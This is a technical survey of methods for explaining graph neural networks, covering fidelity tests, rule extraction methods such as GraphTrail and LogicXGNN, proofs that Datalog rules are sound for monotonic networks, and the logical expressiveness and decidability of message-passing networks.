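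Necessity has the opposite problem. Suppose the network calls a molecule mutagenic if it contains a nitro group (NO₂), and some molecule has two. Either group is a sufficient explanation, but removing it doesn't change the prediction because the other remains, so its Fidelity+ is 0. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some tasks, a minimal subgraph that settles the class scores zero on a faithfulness measure based on both sufficiency and necessity. An explanation that lists every possible cause avoids this, but the paper also shows that such explanations are intractable to find and can be prohibitively large.

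Both tests also run the network on graphs unlike any in its training data. The molecules in Mutagenicity, a standard benchmark, have about 30 atoms on average, and a nitro group has three. Many graph networks classify a molecule by averaging the hidden vectors of its atoms. If some coordinate of these vectors is 1 for each atom in the nitro group and 0 for every other atom, its average is 0.1 for a 30-atom molecule with one nitro group and 1 for the group alone. The network wasn't trained on averages of 1, so its output for the group alone is poor evidence of how it classifies whole molecules.

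*GInX-Eval* (2023) warns that a prediction may change for this reason alone, and not because the removed edges were important. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) found that subgraphs known to be correct explanations, and the graphs left after removing them, had both clearly shifted away from the original graphs. The paper proposes gentler tests, which remove only a random share of the subgraph's edges or put back a random share of the other edges. This keeps the altered graphs closer to the training data, although a molecule missing a few random bonds is still not a real molecule.

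### Planted answers

Another way to score a subgraph is to compare it with a known correct one. Ying and colleagues attached 80 five-node "houses" to a random graph of 300 nodes. They trained a network to tell whether a node was at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or not in one, and counted the edges of the house as the correct explanation. Across four such datasets, GNNExplainer beat the alternatives by 17.1% on average. But Ying and colleagues had set the size of its explanations to the size of the planted structure, which a user with real data would not know.

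A more basic difficulty is that the network may not use the planted structure. A house is a square with a triangle on top, and a network might learn to recognise one from the triangle alone. Scoring explanations against the whole house would then give a method that correctly returns only the triangle a lower score than one that returns the whole house, even though the second explanation is wrong about the network.

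*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) therefore rejects planted answers as a standard when the network doesn't rely on them or predicts poorly. It adds that randomly chosen nodes or edges can recover the planted answer on some benchmarks. The eight explanation methods it tested failed on graphs with larger planted structures.

### Networks that display their own subgraph

Some graph networks have a built-in explanation. One part of the network selects a subgraph, and another part makes the prediction from it. This design does not guarantee that the subgraph contains the reason for the prediction, even though the prediction is made from that subgraph.

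*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that such networks can be as accurate as possible while their explanations are unrelated to how they reach their answers. For example, the selecting part receives the whole molecule, so it can check for a nitro group and display a carbon atom if there is one and a hydrogen atom if there isn't. The predicting part then only has to learn that carbon means mutagenic and hydrogen means harmless. The reader sees a carbon atom as the explanation for why a molecule is mutagenic, even though nearly every molecule in the data contains carbon.

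This explanation even passes the sufficiency test. If we run the network on the carbon atom alone, the selecting part can only select that atom, and the network again predicts "mutagenic". Azzolin, Teso and colleagues found that most measures of faithfulness can fail to flag explanations like this. Such explanations can arise in ordinary training, and a developer can also plant them, for example to hide that a network uses someone's ethnicity. The researchers propose a new measure that flagged them in both cases.

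A simpler check is to run a self-explaining network on its own explanation and compare the second explanation with the first. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) reports that the two often differ, mostly on unimportant edges, while the important edges stay fairly stable. The carbon atom would also pass this check, since the network would display it again.

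### Explaining slightly different graphs

GNNExplainer's mask values look like measures of confidence. In *Verifying Relational Explanations*, Thapa Magar, Shakya and colleagues (2024) estimate how much to trust these values by explaining the same prediction in several variants of the graph. They make the variants by compressing the table of connections into a few repeated patterns and rebuilding the graph from them, which adds some edges and removes others. They use these instead of random variants because real graphs tend to contain many repeated structures.

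GNNExplainer then explains the prediction in each variant, and the method fits a probabilistic model to these explanations to estimate how strongly each pair of connected nodes is associated with the prediction. Finally, the method adds the explanation of the original graph to the model as new evidence. The more this evidence raises the probability for an edge, the more certainty the method assigns to that edge belonging in the explanation.

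To test these scores, Thapa Magar and colleagues removed each node's highest-scoring edge, trained a new network on the remaining graph, and checked whether its predictions differed significantly from the old network's. They did the same with GNNExplainer's scores. On the planted houses and on most tests with Cora, a graph of scientific papers, removing the edges their method chose changed the predictions more. On WebKB, a set of web pages that the network classified with only 50–60% accuracy, the two sets of scores did about equally well.

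Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar graphs, because the new network learns from graphs with the same edges missing. But it also changes what the test measures, since an edge can matter a great deal for training a new network and very little to the one the user wanted explained. The method verifies explanations only in the sense of estimating how uncertain they are.

### From subgraphs to formulas

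A chemist who wants to know how the network treats molecules in general would have to compare hundreds of subgraphs. A single formula could replace them, but someone has to supply its predicates.

Deep relational machines are neural networks whose inputs are yes-or-no features defined in logic, such as whether a molecule has a nitro group attached to a ring, so the predicates already exist. In 2018, Srinivasan, Vig and Bain explained individual predictions of these networks with logical proxies, which are readable rules that approximate the network's predictions on similar inputs. When several rules did this equally well, the researchers chose between them using an expert's opinion of which predicates were relevant. This probably makes the rule more useful to the expert, but it provides no further evidence about the network, because the rejected rules fit just as well.

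An ordinary graph network receives atoms and bonds, so the program also has to find the predicates. In *Generating Explanations for Conceptual Validation of Graph Neural Networks*, Finzel, Saranti and colleagues (2022) tried to get these predicates from relevance scores like GNNExplainer's. Using drawings of symmetrical and unsymmetrical shapes, they learned Prolog rules that separate the more relevant subgraphs from the less relevant ones. However, they simulated the scores based on what a person would expect from a good network, so the experiment shows that a program can turn such scores into rules, but not what any trained network has learned.

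GLGExplainer (2023) uses another program, PGExplainer, to find a subgraph of the input that explains each prediction. It then turns these subgraphs into vectors, groups the vectors into clusters, and fits a formula over the clusters, such as "cluster 1 and not cluster 3". To make the formula readable, it replaces each cluster in it with one subgraph from that cluster.

Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPHTRAIL*, measured how often the formula agreed with the network before and after they replaced each cluster with one representative subgraph. On Mutagenicity, agreement fell from 62% of molecules to 53%. On BAMultiShapes, an artificial dataset of graphs with planted houses, wheels and grids, it fell from 48% to zero. The subgraphs within a cluster had similar vectors but very different structures, so one of them could not represent the rest.

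GraphTrail uses computation trees as the predicates in its formulas. A node's computation tree lists its neighbours, their neighbours, and so on, up to the number of layers in the graph network, and the node's final vector depends only on this tree. GraphTrail collects every distinct tree in the dataset and ranks them by Shapley value, the average change in the network's performance when a tree is added to a selection of the others. It then searches for a short formula that combines the top trees using "and", "or", "not" and "exclusive or" to reproduce the network's predictions. Its formulas agreed with the network on 72% of Mutagenicity and 87% of BAMultiShapes.

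Few people can read a computation tree, so GraphTrail replaces each one with the most common subgraph that produces it. However, different subgraphs can produce the same tree. In a ring of three or six identical nodes, every node has two neighbours, each of which also has two neighbours. A two-layer network gives all these nodes the same vector, so a formula that displays a triangle has the same fidelity as one that displays part of a hexagon. Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge this and regard it as a conflict between readability and faithfulness to the computation. They also note that their formulas can't count how often a structure occurs.

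### LogicXGNN on five small graphs

Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LOGICXGNN*, try to keep each predicate attached to real pieces of graph from the start. They demonstrate the method on five small graphs, each in class 0 or class 1. Every node has a type, A or B, and a degree, which is its number of edges. A network with a single layer gives each node a vector of two numbers, averages them over the graph, and classifies all five graphs correctly. The method then works as follows:

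1. It records the shape of each node's neighbourhood, ignoring the types, and gives every distinct shape a code. With one layer, the neighbourhood is just the node and its direct neighbours.
2. It fits a decision tree to the averaged vectors to find which coordinates separate the network's two answers. In the example, one coordinate is enough, with a threshold of 0.18.
3. It applies this threshold to the individual nodes, so each node gets a 1 if its own value reaches 0.18 and a 0 otherwise.
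4. Each combination of a shape and a bit becomes a predicate. The five graphs contain six such combinations, p₁ to p₆. A predicate is true of a graph if at least one node has that combination.
5. It makes a table of which predicates are true of which graphs, and fits a second decision tree to predict the network's answer. The tree needs only p₃: graphs with p₃ are in class 1, and graphs without it are in class 0.
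6. It translates the predicates into properties of the input. The shape in p₃ is a node with two edges, and no other predicate has that shape, so p₃ becomes "degree 2". The predicates p₁ and p₂ share a shape, and a third decision tree finds that the central node is of type A in p₁ and type B in p₂.

The resulting rule, which anyone can apply by hand, puts a graph in class 1 if at least one node has degree 2 and in class 0 otherwise.

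Real data gives longer rules. In BAMultiShapes, a graph belongs to class 1 if it contains two of the three planted structures. LogicXGNN's formula for class 0, at a moderate level of detail, has ten alternatives and uses predicates numbered as high as 4,495. Geng and colleagues report that the method recovers the complete rule for class 1 at a higher level of detail. One of its published formulas for Mutagenicity contains the alternatives "not p₂, not p₂₀ and not p₁" and "not p₂, not p₂₀ and p₁". These two could be replaced by "not p₂ and not p₂₀", since p₁ makes no difference.

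### Scoring what the reader sees

Geng and colleagues' main criticism of GLGExplainer and GraphTrail is that their fidelity scores are for formulas over clusters or trees, which users never see. They propose *data-grounded fidelity*, which applies the final explanation to each test graph:

```
Fid_D = Σ w(G) · [exactly one class's rule applies to G, and it is the network's class] / Σ w(G)
```

The sums run over the test graphs, and the square brackets equal 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A graph that satisfies no rule, or the rules of both classes, therefore counts as a failure. The weights w(G) compensate for one class being rarer than the other, so a formula that always gives the same class should score about 50%.

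The table compares this with fidelity in the method's own concept space. All figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

| | GLGExplainer, own concepts | GLGExplainer, data-grounded | GraphTrail, own concepts | GraphTrail, data-grounded | LogicXGNN, data-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 57.5 | 31.1 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 82.7 |
| BBBP | 52.5 | no rules | 97.2 | 50.0 | 85.3 |
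| Mutagenicity | 62.2 | 39.0 | 73.9 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| NCI1 | 58.1 | 9.6 | 68.7 | 60.0 | 73.8 |
| IMDB | 53.5 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 35.4 | 74.2 |

On the BBBP dataset, which records whether molecules pass from the blood into the brain, GraphTrail's formula agreed with the network on 97.2% of the molecules, but none of the subgraphs it displayed was chemically valid. Real molecules can't contain chemically impossible fragments, so the displayed rule matched none of them. Every molecule fell into the other class by default, which gives a score of exactly 50%.

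On Mutagenicity, 61.9% of GraphTrail's subgraphs were valid. (The introduction to *LOGICXGNN* says that GraphTrail scored 66% in its own concept space there and that none of its subgraphs was valid. The paper's detailed results contradict this: 66% is the data-grounded score, and the zero belongs to BBBP.)

The impossible fragments come from a bug in GraphTrail's code. When the code converts a tree back into a piece of graph, it assumes that two lists of nodes are in the same order. Sometimes they are not, and then an atom gets the wrong label, which can put a hydrogen atom in a ring. A comment in the code already marked the assumption as incorrect, and GraphTrail's developers confirmed the bug to Geng and colleagues. It could presumably be fixed. The bug did not affect the fidelity score, because the score is calculated without the pictures of the fragments, some of which the developers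 had redrawn by hand for their paper.

LogicXGNN's lead is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. Its predicates can apply when either a known subgraph or a more general rule about the atoms matches, whereas the other methods had to match a subgraph exactly. Geng and colleagues also report its best result across several levels of detail. GraphTrail's original score doesn't weight the classes, which may explain part of its drop. Still, only LogicXGNN finished within 12 hours on three much larger datasets. Its data-grounded fidelity was 87% for Reddit discussion threads, about 65% for GitHub, and below 60% for Twitch, which is not much better than always giving the same answer.

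LogicXGNN's highest scores are the least interesting. On BAMultiShapes, it had a fidelity of 100% for two other types of graph network, but both networks were right only 47.5% of the time. They probably gave every graph the same label, which is easy for a rule to imitate.

### Rules and subgraphs on the same network

In *EDGE*, Sapkota, Köhler and Heindorf (2024) compared the two forms of explanation. They trained R-GCNs, which have one weight matrix per relation, on three knowledge graphs to predict which research group a person belongs to (AIFB), whether a molecule causes mutations (MUTAG), and how a rock unit formed (BGS). PGExplainer and SubgraphX explained the predictions with subgraphs. CELOE and EvoLearner, which learn logical definitions from examples, received the network's yes and no answers and searched for a definition of the cases it had answered "yes" to.

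The table shows how often each explanation agreed with the network. The last row is an estimate calculated from the precision and recall published in *EDGE*.

| | AIFB | MUTAG | BGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CELOE (rules) | 73.9% | 68.2% | 49.0% |
| EvoLearner (rules) | 66.7% | 69.4% | 53.8% |
| PGExplainer (subgraphs) | 90.0% | 75.6% | 70.3% |
| SubgraphX (subgraphs) | 83.9% | 74.4% | 69.7% |
| Always the network's commoner answer | 57% | 66% | 65% |

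The subgraphs agreed with the network more often than the rules did on all three datasets. This is to be expected, because getting a prediction from a subgraph requires running a network on it, whereas a rule has to give the prediction without the network. The subgraph methods also produce a new explanation for every node, but a rule has to cover all the nodes.

For the rocks, the two rule learners agreed with the network less often than a rule that always predicts "no" (last row), and the subgraphs beat that rule by only about five points. The learned rules accepted far too many rocks. EvoLearner's rule covered 94.7% of the rocks that the network accepted, but the network accepted only 43.5% of the rocks that the rule covered.

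On MUTAG, EvoLearner's rule classified 71.8% of the molecules correctly and agreed with the network on 69.4%, so it described the chemistry slightly better than it described the network. The same was true of TREPAN's trees for DNA. Producing rules took one to six minutes per dataset, while PGExplainer took between five minutes and 12 hours.

### Choosing and testing an explanation

For someone with a trained graph network and no way to change it, these results suggest the following procedure:

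1. Decide whether the explanation is for one prediction or for the whole network. A subgraph method suits a single disputed case. A general claim needs a formula, and a subgraph should not be turned into one by guesswork.
2. Write the explanation down exactly as the reader will receive it, and score that version. A separate program, or a person, should apply it without access to the explainer's clusters, trees or vectors. Ambiguous cases count as failures.
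3. Compare the score with a trivial one. For a formula, this is the score for always giving the network's commonest answer. For a subgraph, it is the score of random subgraphs of the same size.
4. Test a subgraph on realistic inputs as well as on fragments. A chemist can replace the nitro group with a hydrogen atom, which leaves a proper molecule, and can add the group to molecules that the network considers harmless.
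5. List other explanations that fit the same results, such as the triangle instead of the house. Build graphs on which they disagree, and run the network on those.
6. Run the explainer again on the same network with a different random seed. If it returns a different subgraph, show the reader both.

The last step requires keeping the network fixed. Geng and colleagues retrained the network for each of three runs, and about two-thirds of LogicXGNN's subgraphs for the Mutagenicity dataset appeared in all three runs, compared with 40% or less for the other two methods. LogicXGNN always gives the same result for the same network, so the remaining variation came from the networks, which may have learned different things.

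An explanation that passes all these checks can still be wrong about untested graphs, and the rule from the five small graphs could fail this way. Suppose the network gives every node of degree 2 a value of 0.6 in the deciding coordinate and every other node 0, and chooses class 1 if the average is at least 0.18. A chain of three nodes has one node of degree 2 and an average of 0.2, so the network and the rule both choose class 1. A graph of ten nodes with one node of degree 2 has an average of only 0.06, so the network chooses class 0, but the rule still gives class 1. The rule could have a fidelity of 100% on a test set of small graphs, and no score on those graphs would reveal the problem. The problem is visible in the network's arithmetic, and any proof that a rule holds for every input has to start from that arithmetic.

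## Proving that a rule holds for a graph network

For some graph networks, running the network on a few datasets of three or four facts each is enough to prove a rule sound, which no ordinary test set can do. The method works only if adding facts never lowers the network's output, and ordinary training usually produces networks that violate this condition.

### Testing a rule on its smallest datasets

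Consider a network with a single layer that flags people who may have flu. It gives each person a score:

```
score(x) = 0.6 · Fever(x) + 0.5 · (number of x's contacts with flu)

predict Suspect(x) if score(x) ≥ 1
```

Fever(x) counts as 1 if the dataset contains that fact and as 0 otherwise. Somebody proposes this rule as a description of the network:

```
Suspect(x) ← Fever(x) ∧ contact(x, y) ∧ Flu(y)
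```

The smallest dataset that satisfies the rule's body has three facts: Fever(alice), contact(alice, bob) and Flu(bob). On this dataset, alice scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the network predicts Suspect(alice), as the rule does.

That result extends to every other dataset. Whenever the rule flags a person, the dataset must contain three facts: the person has a fever, the person has a contact, and that contact has flu. These facts give the person a score of 1.1 whatever the people are called, because the network treats all names alike. Other facts cannot lower the score, since both weights are positive. The network therefore flags everyone the rule flags, which means the rule is sound.

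As the DRUM example showed, two variables can also stand for the same thing. A dataset may contain contact(alice, alice), however odd that is, so the test also has to cover Fever(alice), contact(alice, alice) and Flu(alice). The score is again 1.1. For another rule, this second check makes all the difference:

```
Suspect(x) ← contact(x, y) ∧ Flu(y) ∧ contact(x, z) ∧ Flu(z)
```

With two different infected contacts, alice scores 1.0 and the network flags her. If y and z both refer to bob, she scores 0.5 and the network does not flag her, so the rule is unsound unless it also requires y ≠ z.

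The complete test works like this:

1. Replace the rule's variables with things in every possible way, including ways that use one thing for several variables, but respect any inequalities in the rule.
2. For each way, make a dataset that contains only the facts in the body.
3. Run the network on each dataset and check whether it predicts the head.

A rule is sound if the network derives the rule's conclusion for every way of filling its variables, and any dataset on which the network fails to do so is a counterexample. Up to renaming, there are two ways to fill two variables, five ways to fill three, and 52 ways to fill five. Ten variables allow 115,975 ways, so the test is quick only for short rules.

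*On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2023) proved that this test is exact for networks of any depth in which each node adds up its neighbours' values, provided that no weight is negative and the nonlinear functions meet some mild conditions, as ReLU does. It also proved that each such network has a faithful set of rules. For the flu network, the rules are the first one above and the second with the added condition y ≠ z, because a score can reach 1 only through a fever and one infected contact, or two infected contacts.

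As with DRUM, a finite set of rules is enough because a prediction never needs more than a certain number of neighbours. Tena Cucala and colleagues compute this limit for each layer by working backwards from the threshold. In the flu network, the limit is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 neighbours.

The method in the proof finds rules by testing every possible body up to a certain size. Even for this one-layer network with three predicates, that means 24,024 bodies before any inequalities are added. Tena Cucala and colleagues present this as showing that extraction is possible in principle, and they leave a practical method to later work.

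### Two ways the argument fails

Suppose each vaccinated contact now lowers the score by 0.2. The three-fact dataset still gives 1.1, so the first rule passes the test. But if alice has also met carol, who is vaccinated, alice's score is 0.9 and the network doesn't flag her, although the rule still does.

Averaging has the same effect without any negative weight, as in the R-GCN example. If the network multiplies 0.5 by the share of alice's contacts who have flu, instead of the number, then adding dave as a contact, with no other facts about him, lowers her score from 1.1 to 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85.

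In both cases the test gives the wrong result because the smallest dataset is no longer the hardest. Before using the test, one therefore has to show that the output cannot fall, either by designing the network to guarantee this or by inspecting its weights.

### Building networks that cannot withdraw a prediction

Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues took the first route in *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs*, with what they call monotonic graph neural networks. The weights that multiply hidden vectors cannot be negative, and the nonlinear functions cannot decrease. Each node takes the maximum of its neighbours' values instead of their sum. As in MMDRUM, this prevents counting, so it makes no difference whether two variables stand for the same person. To find out whether a rule is sound, it is then enough to test it on one dataset in which each variable stands for a different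 thing.

A graph network puts labels on nodes, so it can predict Suspect(alice) but has no obvious place to put diagnose(alice, flu). Tena Cucala and colleagues add a node for every pair of things that occur together in some fact, and the labels on that node represent the relations between the two. But Alice and flu do not occur together in any of the five facts in her record, so the pair has no node and the network can't predict her diagnosis, whatever its weights are. It also can't predict that Ann is Carl's grandparent unless some other fact links them.

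The restriction limits how many missing facts the network can find. On the first version of FB15k-237, a benchmark of general facts, 98.5% of the network's predictions were right, but it found only 32.7% of the missing facts. It found 74.0% when the researchers tested it only on pairs that already shared a fact. According to the 2023 paper, one could add a node for every pair, but the rules for these networks would still have bodies shaped like trees, in which variables branch out and never meet again. Such a rule can require that alice has some symptom and that flu has some symptom, but not that the two symptoms are the same.

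Within these limits, the tree-shaped rules that pass the test form a faithful description of the network. Tena Cucala and colleagues extracted the rules with at most two conditions, leaving out any that other rules implied. They found 22 for one benchmark about word meanings and 90,467 for one version of FB15k-237. Replacing the networks with only these short rules lowered the share of facts found by 1.6% on average. A list of 90,000 rules is too long to read in full, but a reader checking one prediction needs only a rule that derives it.

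The test also works for rules that come from somewhere else. AnyBURL, a program that searches for rules directly in data, produced 252 tree-shaped rules for the first version of FB15k-237, and 72 of them were sound for the network. A doctor could also test a textbook rule to learn whether the network follows it in every case.

### Checking the signs of trained weights

Ordinary training gives a network both positive and negative weights. A negative weight only matters for the outputs that depend on it, though, so some predicates might still have sound rules. Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, tried to find those predicates by following the signs of the weights from layer to layer. They call each coordinate of a hidden vector a *channel*, and in the last layer each predicate has its own. The main types are:

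- **Safe**: no negative weight affects the channel anywhere in the network, so new facts cannot lower it.
- **Increasing**: new facts cannot lower the channel, although it may involve negative weights. If a value in one layer can only fall, multiplying it by a negative weight gives a value that can only rise.
- **Stable**: new facts never change the channel.
- **Unbounded**: new facts can push the channel below any level.

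The soundness test works for the first three, but a stable channel is of limited use. By the paper's definition, it cannot depend on any input fact, so the network predicts the channel's predicate either for everything or for nothing. If the network predicts it for everything, every rule with that predicate in its head is sound, including absurd rules.

An unbounded channel has no sound rules. In the flu network with vaccinated contacts, for example, a rule might conclude Suspect(x) when x has a fever and five infected contacts, which give a score of 0.6 + 2.5 = 3.1. Adding eleven vaccinated contacts lowers the score to 0.9. The body of the rule still holds, because no facts were removed, so the rule flags a person whom the network does not. Adding enough vaccinated contacts makes any other rule with the same head fail in the same way.

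In a network with two layers, added facts can act through intermediate nodes, so Morris and colleagues try 1,000 random patterns of labels and relations, looking for one that lowers the channel's value. Finding one proves that the channel is unbounded, but the channel may still be unbounded if they find none.

They applied this to R-GCNs that sum messages instead of averaging them. To know which rules the networks should learn, they chose rules such as "if R(x, y) then S(x, y)", added the rules' conclusions to a benchmark dataset, and trained networks to predict those conclusions. They also trained *clamped* networks, setting every negative weight to zero after each training step. The figures are averages over ten runs.

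| Planted rules | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, clamped | Planted rules sound, standard | Planted rules sound, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word meanings, "if R then S", many examples | 99.66% | 99.67% | 0% | 98% |
| Word meanings, symmetry | 98.95% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| General facts, "if R then S", many examples | 98.87% | 99.67% | 0% | 51.9% |
| Word meanings, some rules with "not" | 89.0% | 66.9% | 0% | 52% |

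In the last row, the share of sound rules refers only to the planted rules without "not".

Every channel of the standard networks was unbounded in every experiment. One standard network was 99.66% accurate on data generated largely from simple rules, but no Datalog rule was sound for it. The clamped network was just as accurate, and 98% of the planted rules were sound for it.

The standard networks may still have learned something like the planted rules. The proof requires only that some number of added neighbours can cancel a prediction, and that number might be larger than any in real data. A network that follows a rule for everybody with fewer than a thousand contacts could therefore count as having no sound rule. Morris and colleagues suggest looser definitions of soundness for later work. For a user checking a particular rule, the most informative figure would be the number of added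 facts needed to break it. One vaccinated contact broke the first flu rule, which would worry a doctor far more than a counterexample that needed a thousand.

In the third row, nearly half of the planted rules were not sound for the clamped networks, even though the networks were 99.67% accurate. These rules failed the basic test because the network did not make the prediction when given only the body of the rule. It must have relied on other facts that usually accompany the body.

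The last row shows what clamping costs when the data require negation. Some of the planted rules there had the form

```
T(x, y) ← R(x, y) ∧ not S(y, z)
```

A clamped network can't learn this, because it would have to withdraw T(x, y) when S(y, z) appears. On a similar dataset, the clamped networks found 85% of the true facts, but only 59% of their predictions were right, which suggests that they had learned the rules without the "not". Morris and colleagues also tried a compromise that removes only the smallest weights, until more than half of the output channels are stable or increasing. On the dataset in the last row, accuracy was 69.6% and 30% of the planted plain rules were sound. This is a poor trade-off, since the fully clamped network was only three points less accurate.

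Clamping did not reduce accuracy on the three standard benchmarks in the same paper. On one, accuracy rose from 60.4% to 91.9%, although part of that gain may come from how the researchers chose the cut-off for a prediction. Their validation data contained few pairs that either network could predict, so they had little to base the choice on. Anyone who needs provable rules should probably train a clamped network first and see whether it loses accuracy. A large loss suggests that the task involves exceptions.

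### What remains provable when a network averages

Graph networks commonly use averaging by default, as the original R-GCN does. Morris and Horrocks removed the negative weights from such networks so that only averaging could lower an output.

In the averaging version of the flu network, a person with a fever and n contacts, one of whom has flu, scores 0.6 + 0.5/n. As n grows, the infected contact's contribution shrinks towards zero. A sound rule has to hold for every n, so adding the condition that a contact has flu cannot make an unsound rule sound.

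Morris and Horrocks turned this into a theorem about a large family of rules, which may use "and", "or", "some neighbour" and "at least k neighbours", nested to any depth. If such a rule is sound for one of their averaging networks, everything it derives can also be derived by simpler sound rules, whose only conditions are on the labels of x itself and on whether x has any neighbour under some relation. The averaging flu network has no sound rule in this family, because a fever and an arbitrary contact give only 0.6.

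The theorem at least makes the search finite. The first version of WN18RR, a benchmark about word meanings, has 360,448 candidate rules of the simple form, and checking each one takes a single run of the network on a tiny dataset. Morris and Horrocks tested them all and found none sound, although the networks were 95.5% accurate.

When nodes represent pairs of things, the simple rules can only infer one relation between x and y from other relations between x and y, in the same order, so they can't state that a relation is symmetric. On the data with planted symmetry rules, the averaging networks reached 100% accuracy although almost no rules were sound for them, while all the planted rules were sound for the clamped networks that add up messages.

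There is still a way to explain any single prediction. Suppose the averaging network flags alice, who has a fever and whose only contact, bob, has flu. This rule is sound:

"x is a suspect if x has a fever and exactly one contact, and that contact has flu."

Because the rule contains the word "exactly", it stops applying if alice meets dave, so dilution cannot make it wrong. For a network with two layers, the rule must describe alice's neighbours and their neighbours in the same way, giving the exact number under each relation. Morris and Horrocks prove that such a rule exists for every prediction their networks make and that it is always sound.

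These rules are long, averaging 25 conditions on LUBM, the benchmark about universities. Morris and Horrocks brought the average down to 11 by looking first for a sound rule of the simple form and using the long kind only where none existed. They found simple rules for all but 22 of 1,990 correct predictions. The search on LUBM only covered simple rules with up to four conditions, so nearly every explanation fits in a line or two. If the average of 11 covers the same 1,990 predictions, the other 22 explanations must average more than 600 conditions, which is too many for a person to use.

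The short rules are readable enough for a person to spot mistakes. Besides the rule that classed everything as a publication, one sound rule classed everyone who advises somebody as an assistant professor. Another, that every research assistant is a graduate student, is sensible. An average of two rules per network had no conditions on LUBM, and the average was 29 on FB15k-237. Allowing negative weights raised the accuracy on LUBM from 91.5% to 97.1%, but none of these proofs applies to networks with negative weights.

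### Which properties a graph network can compute

A richer language might describe networks that Datalog cannot. The usual candidate is first-order logic, which has "and", "or", "not", "there is" and "for all", and can also state that two things are different.

In 2020, Barceló and colleagues determined how much of first-order logic graph networks can compute. According to Benedikt, Lu and Tan's *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (2024), the result covers networks in which nodes receive messages only from their neighbours and the nonlinear function is the truncated ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1. If such a network computes a property of a node, and that property can be stated in first-order logic, it can also be stated in *graded modal logic*. This language combines labels using "and", "or", "not" and the phrase "at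 least k neighbours satisfy ...". For example, p₁ ∧ ◇≥²p₂ means "this node has p₁ and at least two neighbours have p₂" (*Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, 2026).

Conversely, one can build a network for any formula of this kind. *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes the construction, which gives each part of the formula its own coordinate, equal to 1 at nodes where that part is true and 0 at all others. For "at least two contacts have flu", the network counts the infected contacts, subtracts 1 and applies the truncated ReLU, so counts of 0 and 1 give 0 and larger counts give 1. To combine two parts with "and", it adds their coordinates, subtracts 1 and applies the truncated ReLU again.

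First-order logic can express that two of alice's contacts know each other, but graded modal logic cannot, so by the theorem no network of this type computes that property. This agrees with the earlier example of a ring of three and a ring of six, where every node received the same vector.

Graph networks can also compute things that first-order logic cannot express. A network that averages one label over a node's neighbours and compares the result with 0.5 detects whether at least half of them have the label. To see why no formula can do this, consider two versions of alice's contacts:

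- **First version**: 10 contacts with flu and 10 without.
- **Second version**: 10 contacts with flu and 11 without.

"At least half have flu" is true only in the first version. In a game that compares the versions, one player picks a person in either version, and a second player must answer with a matching person in the other. The second player can do this for ten rounds, because each group contains at least ten people and an unused one is always left. Logicians have shown that if the second player can keep answering for k rounds, no formula that nests "there is" and "for all" at most k deep can distinguish the two versions. A deeper formula might distinguish these two, but it would fail on versions with larger groups, so no single formula works for groups of every size. *A Logic for Reasoning About Aggregate-Combine Graph Neural Networks* (2024) uses a game of this kind to show the same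 for "more neighbours with p than with q".

According to *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* (2025), graded modal logic cannot state that at least half of all nodes have a label, even if we add a way to say "at least k nodes anywhere in the graph". This problem does not arise if the network counts only up to a fixed number. *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (2025) matches several types of these networks to parts of first-order logic.

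None of this makes "at least half her contacts have flu" hard for a person to check. It only means that the language of explanation needs to compare numbers. Benedikt and colleagues use logics with exactly this ability, in which a formula can multiply counts by whole numbers, add them up and compare the result with a constant. The flu network with vaccinated contacts, for which no Datalog rule is sound, has a short and faithful description in such a language:

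```
Suspect(x)  if and only if
6 · Fever(x) + 5 · (contacts with flu) − 2 · (vaccinated contacts) ≥ 10
```

This description is just the network's own arithmetic multiplied by ten. It is readable for one layer and three labels. With more layers, the counted properties are themselves defined by such comparisons, and a network with hundreds of channels would give a description as unreadable as its weights. Still, a network with no sound Datalog rules may have a faithful explanation that people can read.

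### When a computer can settle the question

The tests described above work for some networks and some rules. A more ambitious program would take any graph network and any property and either prove the property or find a counterexample. Sälzer (2026), in *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard*, gives the example property that the network never accepts a red node with more than three blue neighbours. The basic version of the problem is to decide whether any graph has a node that the network accepts.

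Whether a program can always answer this question depends on details that look minor. Every network in the table, which follows Sälzer's overview, adds up values from a node's neighbours, and some also add up values from the whole graph.

| Network and graphs | Can a program always answer? |
|---|---|
| Truncated ReLU, neighbours only | Yes, PSPACE-complete |
| Ordinary ReLU, neighbours only | No |
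| Ordinary ReLU, neighbours only, no negative weights | Yes |
| Truncated ReLU, neighbours and whole graph in the same layer | No |
| Limited-precision numbers, neighbours only | Yes, PSPACE-complete |
| Limited-precision numbers, neighbours and whole graph | Yes, NEXPTIME-complete |
| Truncated ReLU, any fractions as labels, few neighbours per node | Yes, NEXPTIME-complete |

A PSPACE-complete problem can be solved with a modest amount of memory, but every known method can take exponential time. A NEXPTIME-complete problem provably has no method that is always fast.

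The first two rows differ only in the nonlinear function. With a truncated ReLU, every coordinate stays between 0 and 1. If the labels are 0 or 1 and the weights are fixed fractions, a coordinate can take only finitely many values, so there are only finitely many kinds of node to consider. This argument fails for an ordinary ReLU because it has no upper limit.

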